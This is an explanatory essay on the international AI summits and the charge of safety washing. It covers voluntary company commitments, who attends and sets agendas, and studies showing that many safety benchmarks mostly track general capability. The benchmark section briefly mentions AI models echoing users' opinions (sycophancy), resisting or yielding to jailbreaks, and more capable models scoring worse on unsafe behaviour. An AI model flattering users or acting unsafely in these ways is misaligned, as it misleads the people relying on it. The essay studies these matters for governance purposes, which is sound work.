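# Safety washing at AI summits and the balance of company, government, academic and civil-society voices

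## The AI summits, their four groups of participants, and the charge of safety washing

The AI summits are international meetings on artificial intelligence that governments have held since 2023. Heads of state, ministers and the chief executives of the leading AI companies attend them, along with a smaller number of academics and campaigners. Four have taken place, at Bletchley Park in England (November 2023), Seoul (May 2024), Paris (February 2025) and New Delhi (February 2026). Geneva is due to host the next on 21 and 22 June 2027, and the United Arab Emirates plans to host one in 2028. At Seoul and New Delhi, companies signed commitments, which are public promises that no law obliges them to keep.

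Critics say the AI summits have given companies a reputation for safety that their promises do not justify. They call this safety washing. Many of them want more seats at the summits for academics and civil-society groups.

### From Bletchley Park to Geneva

The British government convened the first summit, on 1 and 2 November 2023, to discuss frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. *AI Safety Summit 2023* (UK government, 2023) lists the summit's aims as considering the risks and discussing how countries could reduce them together. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, agreed *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (UK government, 2023). The declaration recognises a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models and assigns their developers a "particularly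 strong responsibility" for safety.

Companies did not sign that declaration, but they took part on the second day, when leaders from ten countries and the EU met executives from Amazon Web Services, Anthropic, Google, Google DeepMind, Inflection AI, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. According to the chair's statement, the UK government's *Safety Testing* (2023), everyone present "recognised the importance" of governments and developers collaborating on tests of the next generation of models. The specific plans in the statement are for government work, such as that of Britain's new AI Safety Institute, a public body that tests advanced models. The companies acknowledged that developers have a responsibility to test, but none committed to a specific action by a specific date.

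South Korea and Britain co-hosted the second summit in Seoul on 21 and 22 May 2024 and added innovation and inclusion to safety as goals. Leaders met by video link, and ministers met the next day with officials from OpenAI and Google DeepMind, as the Philippine News Agency reported in *Seoul summit adopts joint ministerial statement on safe, innovative AI*. Ten countries and the EU signed the leaders' declaration, and 27 countries and the EU signed the ministers' statement, according to the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). Separately, 16 organisations agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The Korea Times (2024) summarised their core as a promise not to develop highly advanced AI beyond human control if the company cannot mitigate the risks. More organisations had joined by February 2025, according to the update log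 on the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

France hosted the third summit, in February 2025, with India as co-host. The organisers replaced the word "safety" with "action" and chose a theme of AI in the public interest. According to the AI Now Institute, a US research organisation that studies the power of technology companies, the press mostly remembered President Macron's promotion of French firms in the AI race. Nolan (2026) reported in *India’s AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* that some policymakers now see the Paris summit as the start of a turn from governance towards commerce.

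India's summit, the first in the Global South, took "impact" as its theme. Trustworthy AI was one of seven pillars on the agenda, alongside others such as skills, energy efficiency, science and access to computing resources. Nolan counted 88 countries and international organisations behind the New Delhi Declaration when it came out. The list that India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) published with the text has 90 countries, including the United States and China, plus the EU and the UN's International Fund for Agricultural Development. The declaration is mild. Its signatories mostly "take note of" voluntary schemes, such as a platform for copying successful uses of AI from one region to another. On trustworthy AI, they "recognize the development of" a shared collection of technical tools and benchmarks, which is also voluntary.

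Companies signed a separate document at New Delhi, the New Delhi Frontier AI Impact Commitments. They promised to publish anonymised, aggregated findings about how people use their systems, and to strengthen testing in under-represented languages and cultures. The signatories included Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Meta, and the Indian firms Sarvam, BharatGen, Gnani and Soket AI, according to TelecomLive's *‘New Delhi Frontier AI’ pact pushes inclusive global artificial intelligence*. Reporters at Time magazine noted that the document did not overtly mention the earlier summits' efforts on AI risk.

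Switzerland has chosen "Bridging Innovation and Trust" as the theme for the 2027 summit, as the Swiss Federal Office of Communications announced in *Geneva AI Summit 2027* (2026). The Swiss president said in a speech in New Delhi that the plan is for the Emirates to host the next summit in 2028, as Swissinfo reported in *Switzerland to host 2027 world summit on artificial intelligence* (2026).

The summit series has no founding treaty, permanent secretariat or fixed membership. The leaders' texts were backed by 28 countries at Bletchley, ten at Seoul and 90 at New Delhi. The choice of host is also informal. In January 2026 the Swiss cabinet confirmed that it was willing to hold a summit and left the final decision to the Delhi meeting a few weeks later (Swiss Federal Council, *AI Summit 2027*, 2026). The host then picks the theme and draws up the guest list, and attendance is usually by invitation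 only.

This looseness makes promises less likely to last. A new host has no duty to check what became of the previous summit's commitments and, as the New Delhi document shows, can easily start on a different subject. But the looseness may also be necessary for the large powers to attend at all. Michael Kratsios, the White House official who spoke for the United States in New Delhi, told delegates that his government would "totally reject global governance of AI". The United States, where many of the signatory companies have their headquarters, would probably have stayed out of a body with binding membership rules.

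### What each group can supply

Multi-stakeholder participation usually means that companies, governments, academics and civil society all take part in a process. Civil society here means organisations outside government and business, such as rights groups, trade unions and consumer bodies. Governments agreed at Bletchley that all of these actors "will need to work together". At Seoul they affirmed a need to "actively include" a wide range of voices, as Computer Weekly reported in *AI Seoul Summit* (2024), and at New Delhi they again backed a multi-stakeholder approach. These endorsements do not settle how much say each participant has, since a trade unionist who speaks for three minutes in a public session and a company lawyer who edits the draft have both taken part.

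The argument for having all four groups is that each holds something the others lack.

Companies have the models and decide what to train, what to test and when to release. Where no law applies, a company is bound only by the commitments it makes itself. Companies also have the technical means to fix a fault once somebody finds it.

Governments can use law and public authority to make promises legally binding, set standards, and require developers to open their systems to outside tests. At Bletchley they accepted an "increasing role" in seeing that such tests happen.

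Academics contribute methods and evidence for judging whether a test measures what a company claims it measures and whether others can replicate a reported result. Companies and government institutes also employ capable researchers, so university scientists differ mostly in their freedom to publish unwelcome findings.

Civil society groups know the people whom AI systems affect, including people who never chose to use one, and they can embarrass those who break promises. They are also the group least able to afford to attend the summits. *Collective Stewardship*, by the Global Network Initiative, a human-rights body in the technology sector, describes a consultation whose participants said that visa refusals and travel costs keep many of these groups away.

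Companies are at the summits because they supply what nobody else can, but they also have the most to lose from a strict rule. This gives them a conflict of interest, meaning that they help to set a rule whose content could benefit or harm them. For example, a company that keeps a promise to halt a dangerous project may have to give up a product. A conflict of interest does not imply misconduct, and a company that has one may still help to write a good rule.

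Host governments have conflicts of interest too. In the same week that India announced the company commitments, its electronics minister said he expected over $200 billion of investment in AI and related technology within two years. Microsoft, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all used the summit to announce spending, partnerships or offices in India. A government seeking investment from those firms has a reason to demand less of them. Academics and campaigners depend on funders, and critics of the Bletchley agenda complained that billionaires worried about existential risk had paid for policy fellows inside the British and American governments. Adding more groups to a meeting therefore adds more interests, in the hope that they will oppose one another.

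### Safety washing and its relatives

Safety washing means gaining a reputation for safety through claims or commitments that do little to reduce risk. The term comes from greenwashing, the charge that a company advertises its care for the environment while its operations stay much the same. The broader charge of ethics washing, that companies use the language of ethics to avoid scrutiny or regulation, came between the two. *Competing Visions of Ethical AI* (Wilfley, Ai and Sanfilippo, 2026) describes ethics washing as ethics becoming "a reputational asset rather than a binding constraint".

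To measure how OpenAI's vocabulary changed, the same researchers counted the words in 424 articles that the developer of ChatGPT had published on its website up to July 2025. Only 16 of the articles, or 3.8 per cent, contained "ethics" or a related form, and most of those used it once in passing. In 2024 alone, "safe" and its variants appeared 687 times and "ethics" seven times. OpenAI's research publications used the vocabulary of ethics more often, in 31 of the 180 that the team reviewed. Wilfley and colleagues interpreted the website figures as a narrowing of what the company was willing to discuss in public. Word counts cannot show whether OpenAI backed its language with safety work, but they do suggest why critics of AI companies needed a new term, since OpenAI, at least, had come to rely on the word "safety" for its reputation.

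On 23 November 2023, three weeks after Bletchley, Roel Dobbe of Delft University of Technology applied the term to the summit in *‘Safety Washing’ at the AI Safety Summit* (2023), an essay for AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms in society. He drew on safety engineering, the discipline behind aviation and nuclear safety, where engineers learned that more reliable software does not always make a safer system, because harm arises from how software interacts with its users, other machines and institutions. He argued that AI companies were working only on the model, making its answers more acceptable. He added that the models had grown too complex for anyone to sign off on their quality, and that the firms building products on them could not look inside. He concluded that a "safe frontier model" was an oxymoron and that world leaders had lent their legitimacy to a veneer of safety.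 He also objected that the guest list left out groups already suffering harm from AI systems.

Dobbe complained that the companies' methods do not make AI safe, and that the summit focused on speculative catastrophes instead of documented harms to workers, artists and people whose rights AI systems had violated. Only the first complaint is a charge of safety washing in the strict sense, because a company could keep a promise about catastrophic risk, and reduce that risk, while doing nothing about the documented harms.

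Critics also disagree about which dangers matter. The AI Now Institute faults the summits' formal commitments for covering a narrow set of future risks and neglecting labour, competition and children's safety. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on catastrophic risk, complained after the New Delhi summit that the official outcome no longer covered loss of control, national security or child safety. They agree that the texts require little of companies.

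Even in its strict sense, people apply the label to three kinds of conduct that have little in common.

A company may make a false claim. Dobbe's example is the Peanut Corporation of America, whose peanuts carried salmonella in 2008 although the company took part in a certification scheme. When tests came back positive, the chief executive had staff retest until they got a negative, and the company reused old negative results to cover new positive ones. Nine people died, and in 2015 a court sentenced the chief executive to 28 years in prison. Dobbe predicted that AI companies might retest their models in the same way, but offered no evidence that any had.

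A company may make a claim that is true but trivial because it requires the company to change almost nothing. The New Delhi promise to publish usage figures comes close to this, if it is treated as a safety measure. A firm that already studies its customers gives up little by releasing the totals, and releasing them doesn't make any dangerous model safer. The promise on languages is more substantial, since tests in Hindi or Swahili may catch failures that English tests miss. Nolan's report for Fortune still classed both as safety commitments.

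A company may also make a commitment sincerely and abandon it later, when competition or financial pressure makes it hard to keep. In her 2025 book on OpenAI, which Wilfley and colleagues draw on, the journalist Karen Hao argues that unenforceable ethical statements masked departures from earlier commitments to openness and collaboration. If OpenAI's founders meant what they first said about openness, "washing" is the wrong word for the original promise, though it may still fit the later statements that masked the departure from it.

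These differences matter because they call for different evidence. Exposing a false claim requires access to the company's test records. Anyone who knows the industry can spot a trivial commitment on the day of signing by asking what the company would have done without it. An abandoned commitment can be found only later, by checking whether the company kept it.

It is not obvious that a professor or a rights group with a seat at a summit could do any of this, so the proposal to widen participation raises three questions. Why would the presence of outsiders make a company's promise stronger? What has happened to such promises so far, in AI and in other industries, with and without outsiders involved? And if outsiders do take part, who should choose them, who should pay for them, and what should they have the right to see?

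## How a safety commitment becomes hollow, and what outside voices are meant to change

A safety commitment can lose its substance at any of five steps: someone chooses the topic, someone drafts the text, companies sign it, they carry it out or fail to, and someone later revises or replaces it.

### From the choice of topic to the rewrite

An easy way to avoid making an unwelcome promise is to keep its subject off the agenda. *The Contestation of Tech Ethics* (Green, 2021), a review of how technology companies use the language of ethics, describes a precedent from biology. In the 1970s, biologists who feared public control of genetic engineering met at Asilomar in California to show that they could govern themselves. The organisers left biological warfare and human genetic engineering off the agenda, and the participants treated what remained as a technical problem that only biologists could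 credibly discuss. Checking whether the biologists had kept their word would therefore have revealed nothing about the two most controversial uses.

A vaguely worded promise is hard to break. In 2023 the White House obtained eight voluntary commitments from 15 AI companies, and Apple joined them in July 2024. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang et al., 2025) scored the 16 companies and found that the text gave no criteria for deciding whether a company had done enough. In one passage the companies "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", and to advancing safety research and privacy. A firm with one safety researcher and a firm with 500 could both claim to have kept that promise. To score the companies, the researchers had to turn the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions.

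Vague language is not always meant to deceive, since people who disagree about what fairness requires can still agree on the word. Green cites two 2019 surveys that found broad agreement on principles among AI ethics guidelines, though one also found serious conflict over what those principles meant in practice.

When a company signs a safety commitment, it gets good press, a place beside a head of government and perhaps some relief from the threat of legislation. Green draws on an ethnographic study of Silicon Valley in which speakers at ethics events routinely described ethics as self-regulation that would stave off government regulation. The burdens, such as extra testing and delayed products, come later, when fewer people are watching.

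A company holds most of the evidence about how it implements a commitment. The White House set up no mechanism for monitoring its commitments, and only one of the eight commitments required companies to report anything to the public. Wang and colleagues therefore warn that a company with a poor score may have done the work without publishing proof of it. Companies can also influence what their own staff publish. Green reports that Google tried to have a paper on the harms of large language models retracted and fired two of its authors, Timnit Gebru and Meg Mitchell, who led the company's Ethical AI team. Google said the paper had ignored recent technical fixes.

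Finally, a commitment can become hollow if someone rewrites it. The White House commitments of July 2023 covered models more powerful overall than any then on the market. When eight more companies signed in September, the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signatory's own best. The change was sensible, because under the first wording a company with weaker models could have signed and had no obligations until it overtook the leaders. But changing a few words had altered companies' obligations within two months, and a later edit could just as easily have narrowed them.

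A company can change a policy it wrote itself without a government's agreement. After employees objected, Google withdrew from Project Maven, a Pentagon programme for analysing drone footage, and then published ethical guidelines for AI. Several years later, according to Green, it was aggressively seeking new defence contracts.

### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a company gains credit worth 12 by signing a commitment. It loses 10 if it keeps the commitment and 50 if it is caught breaking it. A company that does not sign gains and loses nothing.

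Signing and keeping the promise always yields 12 − 10 = 2. Signing and breaking it yields 12 minus 50 times the chance of being caught. The table also shows the payoffs when the credit for signing falls to 8.

| The company's choice | Breaches caught 10% of the time | Breaches caught 40% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Credit 12: sign and keep | 2 | 2 |
| Credit 12: sign and break | 7 | −8 |
| Credit 8: sign and keep | −2 | −2 |
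| Credit 8: sign and break | 3 | −12 |
| Do not sign | 0 | 0 |

With credit at 12, better checking leads the company to keep a promise it would otherwise break. The switch comes when the chance of a penalty reaches 20 per cent, where the expected penalty (50 × 0.2) equals the cost of keeping the promise. The size of the credit doesn't affect that switch, because the company has already received it, but it does affect the earlier decision about whether to sign.

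With credit at 8, the company won't keep its promise however closely it is checked, because keeping it costs more than the signature is worth. With checking at 40 per cent, the company does best not to sign. The public loses no protection, because under lighter checks the company would have signed and broken its promise. But the host government loses a signature, which gives it a reason to prefer light checks.

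Checking can also drive away honest companies. If inspections add 3 to the cost of keeping the promise, through staff time and disclosure, a company that receives credit worth 12 goes from a net gain of 2 to a net loss of 1 and has no reason to sign. A company that expects strict checks also gains more from weakening the text. If its lawyers can weaken the promise until keeping it costs only 1, the company gains 11 with no risk of being caught. Stricter checking therefore makes the drafting and later rewrites more worth contesting.

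Real companies can't quantify these things, and some would take the precautions even without promising to, because they believe in them. The example applies to undecided companies.

### When the published evidence misleads

Catching 40 per cent of breaches requires evidence of whether a promise was kept. Much of what companies publish about safety is scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions with a marking rule. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, asked whether these scores improve simply because models are getting better at everything. They used "safetywashing" more narrowly than the summits' critics do, to mean passing off a general gain in ability as progress in safety.

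The researchers recorded the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of general ability, in subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They then reduced each model's 12 scores to one with principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores on which the models differ most. This capability score captured about 71 per cent of the variation in the models' scores.

Next, the researchers used Spearman's correlation to compare the models' ranking on capability with their ranking on each safety benchmark. It is 1 when two rankings match exactly, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other. The capability tests correlated with one another at 0.675 on average, so a safety benchmark that correlates with capability that strongly is hard to tell apart from another capability test. The researchers called any correlation below 0.4 low.

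The table gives some of their results, arranged so that a higher benchmark score always means a safer model.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long passages (used in research on supervising very capable models) | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral norms | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
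| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 0.29 |
| Human-written jailbreaks | Resisting prompts designed to defeat a model's safeguards | −0.31 |
| Sycophancy | Not echoing the user's opinion | −0.67 |
| WMDP, biosecurity part | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −0.88 |

Scores on around half of the safety benchmarks correlated closely with capability, and the correlations with the computing power used in training were similar. A company could train a larger model that is more useful to a weapons maker and report its better TruthfulQA score as progress on safety.

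A test's scoring formula can produce the effect by itself. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. The Brier score, a common measure of calibration, adds the calibration error to a second term that shrinks as the model becomes more accurate. Across language models, the Brier score correlated with accuracy at 0.96, while a measure of calibration error alone correlated at 0.20.

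Ren and colleagues also give an industry example involving BBQ, a test of social bias. Some of its questions have answers stated in the text, and its designers included these only for comparison with the ambiguous questions. Scores on these easier questions had a correlation of 0.77 with capability, yet Google DeepMind had reported them as a safety metric.

The paper names three sources of safetywashing. Work by safety teams or well-known safety researchers counts as safety research by default. Companies report flattering metrics for public relations, especially under public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. Researchers describe ordinary capability work as safety to win grants. The correlations do not test these explanations, but if they are right, academics and non-profit groups can safetywash too.

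A reader of *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, the forum post that accompanied the paper, objected that newer models are more capable and have also had more safety work, so capability and safety scores could rise together without one causing the other. Picking models with extra safety training could also lower a correlation. One of the paper's authors accepted that the figures depended on the choice of models and benchmarks, but defended them as a practical starting point.

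Later work supports part of the objection. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined R-Judge, a benchmark that tests whether a model can spot unsafe behaviour in records of AI agents' actions. Among the first nine models tested, the share of harmless records a model correctly identified as safe had a correlation of 0.85 with its general knowledge, but among 20 models the correlation was only 0.16. R-Judge's headline score had a correlation of 0.76 with general knowledge. The headline score was also flawed because a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

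Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks for *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, and their results came closer to the original finding. Rankings on tests of ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behaviour each correlated more strongly with capability than with other tests of the same kind, though more capable models did worse on privacy and unsafe behaviour. Accuracy on BBQ, often the only bias result reported in recent commercial releases, behaved more like a measure of reasoning than of bias. The researchers caution that safety may have many dimensions, so disagreement between two safety tests does not prove that either is badly made.

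A benchmark that is independent of capability may still miss the danger a commitment is about. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81 per cent tested only for risks their designers had specified in advance. Only 36 distinguished between more and less severe harm. A company that has promised to test for severe risks could run dozens of these benchmarks and publish every score, and outsiders still could not judge whether it had kept that promise.

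### What outsiders could add at each step

People who do not sell AI systems have less reason to keep an awkward subject off the agenda. During drafting, they can ask what evidence would show that a company had broken the promise, and press for wording that specifies it. When the text is ready to sign, they can refuse to praise it if it is weak, so that companies get less credit for signing. Once the promise is in force, they can look for breaches, which makes cheating more likely to be caught. If a company later weakens its policy, they can compare the old and new texts and publicise the changes.

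Some of these tasks, such as detecting a breach, require more than attending a summit. An outsider who joins a drafting group but cannot block anything may make matters worse by lending the result credibility. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2020), a study of company money in universities, reports that some outside members of the Partnership on AI, which large technology companies founded, concluded that their presence served mainly to legitimise the organisation.

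The argument also assumes that outsiders want strict promises, and their own interests may point the other way.

### Who pays the outsiders

Governments want investment from the companies whose promises they are collecting, as the New Delhi summit showed. Some officials also have personal interests at stake. *Big AI's Regulatory Capture* (Birhane, Angius and colleagues, 2026) examines how AI companies influence the rules meant to constrain them. Dobbe, who applied the term safety washing to Bletchley, co-wrote it. According to the University of Edinburgh's *Study maps how 'Big AI' influences AI laws and oversight*, the research found policymakers who had gone on to work for or advise large AI companies, many significant company donations to political parties, and officials who owned shares in regulated firms.

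Academics often take company money. Abdalla and Abdalla looked up the funding of the computer science professors at Toronto, MIT, Stanford and Berkeley. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77 (52 per cent) had at some point received a grant or award from a large technology company. When they also counted graduate funding and past employment, the figure rose to 125 of 148 (84 per cent). Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the corresponding shares were 19 of 33 (58 per cent) and 32 of 33 (97 per cent).

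The 97 per cent figure leaves out 16 ethics professors whose histories the researchers could not establish. With them included, the confirmed share is 65 per cent. A single internship years earlier was enough for a professor to be counted. The four universities are among the richest in the field. Abdalla and Abdalla accept that their figures cannot be generalised to all academics.

The figures also don't show that money changed anyone's conclusions. Abdalla and Abdalla argue that money mainly influences which questions researchers study, and they compare it with tobacco funding. The American tobacco industry's research council paid for much sound science, but the people who controlled its funds, usually lawyers, refused proposals that acknowledged smoking was dangerous. The industry could therefore benefit from what went unstudied even if the scientists it funded were entirely honest.

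Newer figures are lower because they are based on papers instead of careers. *Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (2025) found that large technology companies funded 10 per cent of papers at the top AI conferences between 2018 and 2022. About 61 per cent of papers had funding of some kind, mostly from public and non-profit bodies. The share with industry funding rose from 0.6 per cent in 1998 to 11 per cent in 2020, then fell to 9 per cent in 2022. These figures are compatible with the earlier ones, because a professor who once held a company fellowship may write dozens of papers with public money.

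Researchers with financial ties to AI companies can still criticise those companies' practices. Several of the researchers in Desai and colleagues' study work at Microsoft Research, and others acknowledge support from Microsoft, Google or OpenAI, yet their paper criticises a test that companies rely on in their own releases. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* (2023), a study of industry's role in language research, cites evidence that academics with industry funding publish more and can take up more novel questions.

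The evidence on civil society consists of individual cases and arguments. *Collaboration or Corporate Capture?* also cites Goldenfein and Mann, who argued in 2023 that company funding of digital-rights groups can lead to misrepresentation of the public interest. Money from a company's rival causes problems too. The Campaign for Accountability, a non-profit critical of Google, took money from Oracle, and Google cited this as a reason to doubt the group's work. Abdalla and Abdalla point out that Google was using the same argument its critics make about research that Google funds.

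A group that takes no company money still has its own priorities. One that campaigns on catastrophic risk may give up a clause on workers' rights to save a clause on loss of control, and a trade union may do the reverse, so neither represents the public as a whole.

### Interests that check one another

Outsiders can be useful even when they have a stake in the outcome. Oracle's funding gave the Campaign for Accountability a motive to investigate things Google would have preferred to leave unexamined, and readers could check the findings regardless of who paid for them. Courts similarly rely on hearing from two lawyers who each want to win.

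Suppose that, in the earlier example, four groups each have an independent 10 per cent chance of catching a breach. The chance that at least one catches it is 1 − 0.9⁴, or about 34 per cent, which is well above the 20 per cent at which the company starts to keep its word.

Independence is the difficult condition to meet. If all four groups read the same report, written by the company, they will miss the same things and the chance stays near 10 per cent. If the company funds two of them, those two may be slow to publish what they find. A host government that wants the company's next data centre also has an interest in an undemanding text. A summit with all four groups may therefore have only one or two independent checks, depending on who pays each participant and what each is allowed to see.

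### The companies' case for a smaller room

Companies can argue that they know the technology best. A paper in *Science*, summarised by MIT Sloan, found that industry now leads basic AI research that universities used to dominate. Someone who has never trained a large model may demand a test that cannot be run or a safeguard that is easy to evade. That is a good reason to include the companies' engineers, but a weaker reason to exclude others. Part of the companies' advantage comes from secrecy. Abdalla and Abdalla say critical research is nearly impossible unless companies open up systems they protect as trade secrets, so academics who want to do such research have to accept a conflict of interest.

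Confidentiality is a better argument against disclosure. A company that told a large meeting how it guards its model weights, the files that contain a trained model, would help thieves. Some information also belongs to other companies or to governments, and a signatory may have no right to release it. Wang and colleagues accept both points in their study of the White House commitments, but think most companies could disclose more than they do without harming their security or profits. For example, a company can confirm that it has a programme for detecting insider threats without describing how it works.

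Companies can also argue that voluntary commitments are faster than laws. Seven companies had signed up with the White House by July 2023 and eight more by September, and few legislatures could have passed a law in that time. Voluntary commitments also let companies try different methods and apply one approach across countries with different legal systems. Each additional party to the drafting brings more objections to settle, and a text that takes three years may describe models nobody uses any more. The argument about speed applies mainly to drafting. Wang and colleagues suggest that, six months after signing, companies publish an account of what they have done, which outsiders could examine without delaying the original agreement.

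## Who is admitted to the summits and who sets the agenda

Taking part in an AI summit can mean attending it, choosing its topics, meeting the leaders or changing the text they sign. The host government largely controls all four. Since 2023, hosts have let many more people attend, but the influence of academics and civil-society groups over the topics has grown much less, and they still have no clear way to change the text.

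### Who could attend

The UK government's *AI Safety Summit: confirmed attendees* (2023) lists 120 governments and organisations that planned to attend the Bletchley summit, not counting the British hosts. The UK government's participants list for Seoul has 50.

| Group | Bletchley, 2023 | Seoul, 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Governments | 27 (23%) | 20 (40%) |
| Multilateral organisations | 7 (6%) | 3 (6%) |
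| Academia and civil society | 46 (38%) | 9 (18%) |
| Companies and related bodies | 40 (33%) | 18 (36%) |

Academia and civil society together made up the largest group at the Bletchley summit, but companies outnumbered them two to one at Seoul.

The categories are loose, however. The academic and civil-society group at Bletchley included the Partnership on AI, which technology companies founded, and the Advanced Research and Invention Agency, a state research funder. The agency's chair, Matt Clifford, was one of the Prime Minister's two representatives for the summit. The Technology Innovation Institute, a research centre in Abu Dhabi, was listed under academia at Bletchley and under industry at Seoul. Neither list includes a trade union.

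On 30 October 2023, two days before the Bletchley summit opened, more than 100 organisations, academics and campaigners published an open letter to the British Prime Minister, Rishi Sunak. The letter was coordinated by the Trades Union Congress, the Open Rights Group and Connected by Data, which campaigns for communities to have a say over data and AI. The signatories included Amnesty International and union federations from Britain, Europe and the United States. Computer Weekly's *UK government AI Summit already branded ‘missed opportunity’* also lists the International Trade Union Confederation, whose affiliates have 191 million members, as a signatory.

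Cantwell-Corn set out the letter's three main complaints for Connected by Data in *AI Summit is dominated by Big Tech and a “missed opportunity”*. The signatories said the organisers had marginalised the workers and communities most affected by AI, and that civil society's involvement had been "selective and limited". They also objected to the plan for a closed-door event focused on remote existential risks from systems "built by the very same corporations who now seek to shape the rules". They wanted attention for harms that people already suffer, such as dismissal by algorithm, unfair profiling for loans and predictive policing, and asked for an "equal seat at the table" for the people most exposed.

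The official list supports the complaint about workers. The complaint about civil society is more debatable, because 46 academic and civil-society bodies had places, including two of the letter's signatories, Mozilla and the AI Now Institute. But the word "selective" was fair, because the government chose who came and nobody outside it could nominate a representative.

Clifford, one of the organisers, defended the short guest list by writing that Bletchley Park was small and that he wanted a tightly focused meeting, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Summit will be limited to ‘about 100 attendees’* (2023). About 150 people came. Tech Monitor reported that he also argued the summit should bring in the companies with the most powerful models because they needed the most scrutiny, while firms with a narrower focus should be free to innovate. Start-up investors also objected to this, because it left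 out smaller firms.

Clifford had his own conflict of interest. He ran Entrepreneur First, which helps people build technology start-ups, and returned to it within days of the summit. But the guest list he defended left out most start-ups, so it did not obviously favour his business.

The government also pointed to its consultation before the summit. According to the UK government's *AI Safety Summit: summary of pre-Summit engagement* (2023), places at Bletchley were limited, so officials and partners such as the Royal Society and the Alan Turing Institute held 24 events, which hundreds of people and organisations attended. Ciaran Martin, a professor of public management, defended the summit more generally in the University of Oxford's *Expert comment* (2023), arguing that critics were comparing it with a better event that nobody would have held.

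Some of those invited were also dissatisfied. Twelve organisations and academics issued the Center for Democracy & Technology's *Post-Summit Civil Society Communique* (2023) on the first day. They described themselves as "a limited few" who could not speak for all the communities AI affects, and they wanted more people from outside the Global North. They also asked for enforceable regulation instead of voluntary measures, and for research free of industry influence. They wrote that companies must not "assign and mark their own homework". Sunak used almost the same phrase when he closed the summit. He agreed that companies should not be the only ones to test their models, but he did not agree that it was time for new laws.

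The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, was one of the nine academic and civil-society organisations at Seoul. Its UK policy lead, Matt Davies, said in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit review* that the shortage of unions and civil-society groups at Bletchley had "not necessarily been remedied". Cantwell-Corn argued in the same article that corporate influence extended beyond the guest list, because company money and computing power shape the views of the academics a government might invite. Inviting more academics would therefore not solve that problem.

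The Paris summit was larger, with over 1,000 attendees according to Alanoca and Okolo (2026) in *What got lost in the global AI summit circuit?*, but access to the main summit remained restricted. New Delhi was the first summit in the series to admit the general public, and it recorded 600,000 participants. That figure is not comparable with a count of invited delegates, since most visitors to a week-long public event never meet a negotiator. Admitting the public also didn't make it equally easy for everyone to attend. Alondra Nelson, a former director of the White House science office, pointed out that the dates coincided with the Lunar New Year and the start of Ramadan.

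### Who chose the topics

Each host has set its own agenda. The British government published five objectives for Bletchley before holding its 24 consultation events. Participants broadly accepted the frontier AI risks the government had chosen to focus on, but they also raised deepfakes, discrimination and job losses. The government cautioned in its summary that these were not necessarily majority views. Outsiders could comment on the objectives, but there is little sign that they could change them.

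Some critics thought companies had influenced the agenda too. Scientific American's *AI Needs Rules, but Who Will Get to Make Them?* noted that the official programme used the phrase "frontier AI", which resembles the name of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. The forum attended both the Bletchley and Seoul summits. Shared vocabulary is weak evidence of industry capture, since officials may adopt an industry's term for convenience.

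The organisers denied that they had ignored present harms. Clifford and Emran Mian, a senior official, testified a week after the summit, in the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Oral evidence* (2023). Clifford told MPs that researchers from the new AI Safety Institute had opened one session with a demonstration of social bias, in which a model gave less ambitious advice when it had cues that the user was working class. The programme also covered election disruption, online safety and global inequality. But he acknowledged that the summit had focused particularly on catastrophic risk.

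He also told the committee that the hosts would decide the agendas of the next summits, although Britain had pitched those meetings to them as AI safety summits. The hosts soon set their own agendas, and by Paris the title no longer included the word "safety".

France gave outsiders a larger formal role than previous hosts had, through working groups and a steering committee with members from several sectors. The summit's five work streams covered jobs, public services, culture and innovation, trust, and international AI governance, according to Computer Weekly's *AI Action Summit review*. Unions and consumer groups had long asked for discussion of topics such as work and public services. But Hickok, Mohan and colleagues (2026), in *Multistakeholder Promises and Power Gaps in Global AI Summits*, judged that the committee and working groups had "variable impact". Attendees told Computer Weekly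 that they had spoken more freely at fringe events, especially about the concentration of the AI market in a few companies.

India also created working groups and expert groups, and it accredited events that outside organisations held before the summit. The day before the summit opened, Apar Gupta, a lawyer who founded the Indian digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation, analysed 793 public events on the main programme. Gupta (2026), in *India’s ‘AI Impact Summit’ Promises Little More Than Spectacle*, found that central and state government bodies had helped to organise about 40 per cent of them. Multinational companies, industry associations and start-ups accounted for another 35 per cent.

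Those percentages leave roughly 200 events for everyone else, more than the number of people who attended Bletchley. Outsiders had many more chances to speak at New Delhi than at any earlier summit, but mostly outside the most important sessions. Gupta also ran a rough keyword check of the programme and found many uses of words such as "innovation", "growth" and "productivity". Terms like "accountability", "surveillance" and "discrimination" were mostly missing from the titles of high-level plenaries.

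His figures are best treated as estimates. Gupta did not explain how he classified events with several organisers, and he seems to have grouped academic institutions close to the government with the government itself. His count gives a packed plenary the same weight as a panel in a side room. A ministry can also invite its critics to speak at a session it organises. Gupta is a critic of the Indian government, and no one appears to have repeated the count.

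### Who was in the room with leaders

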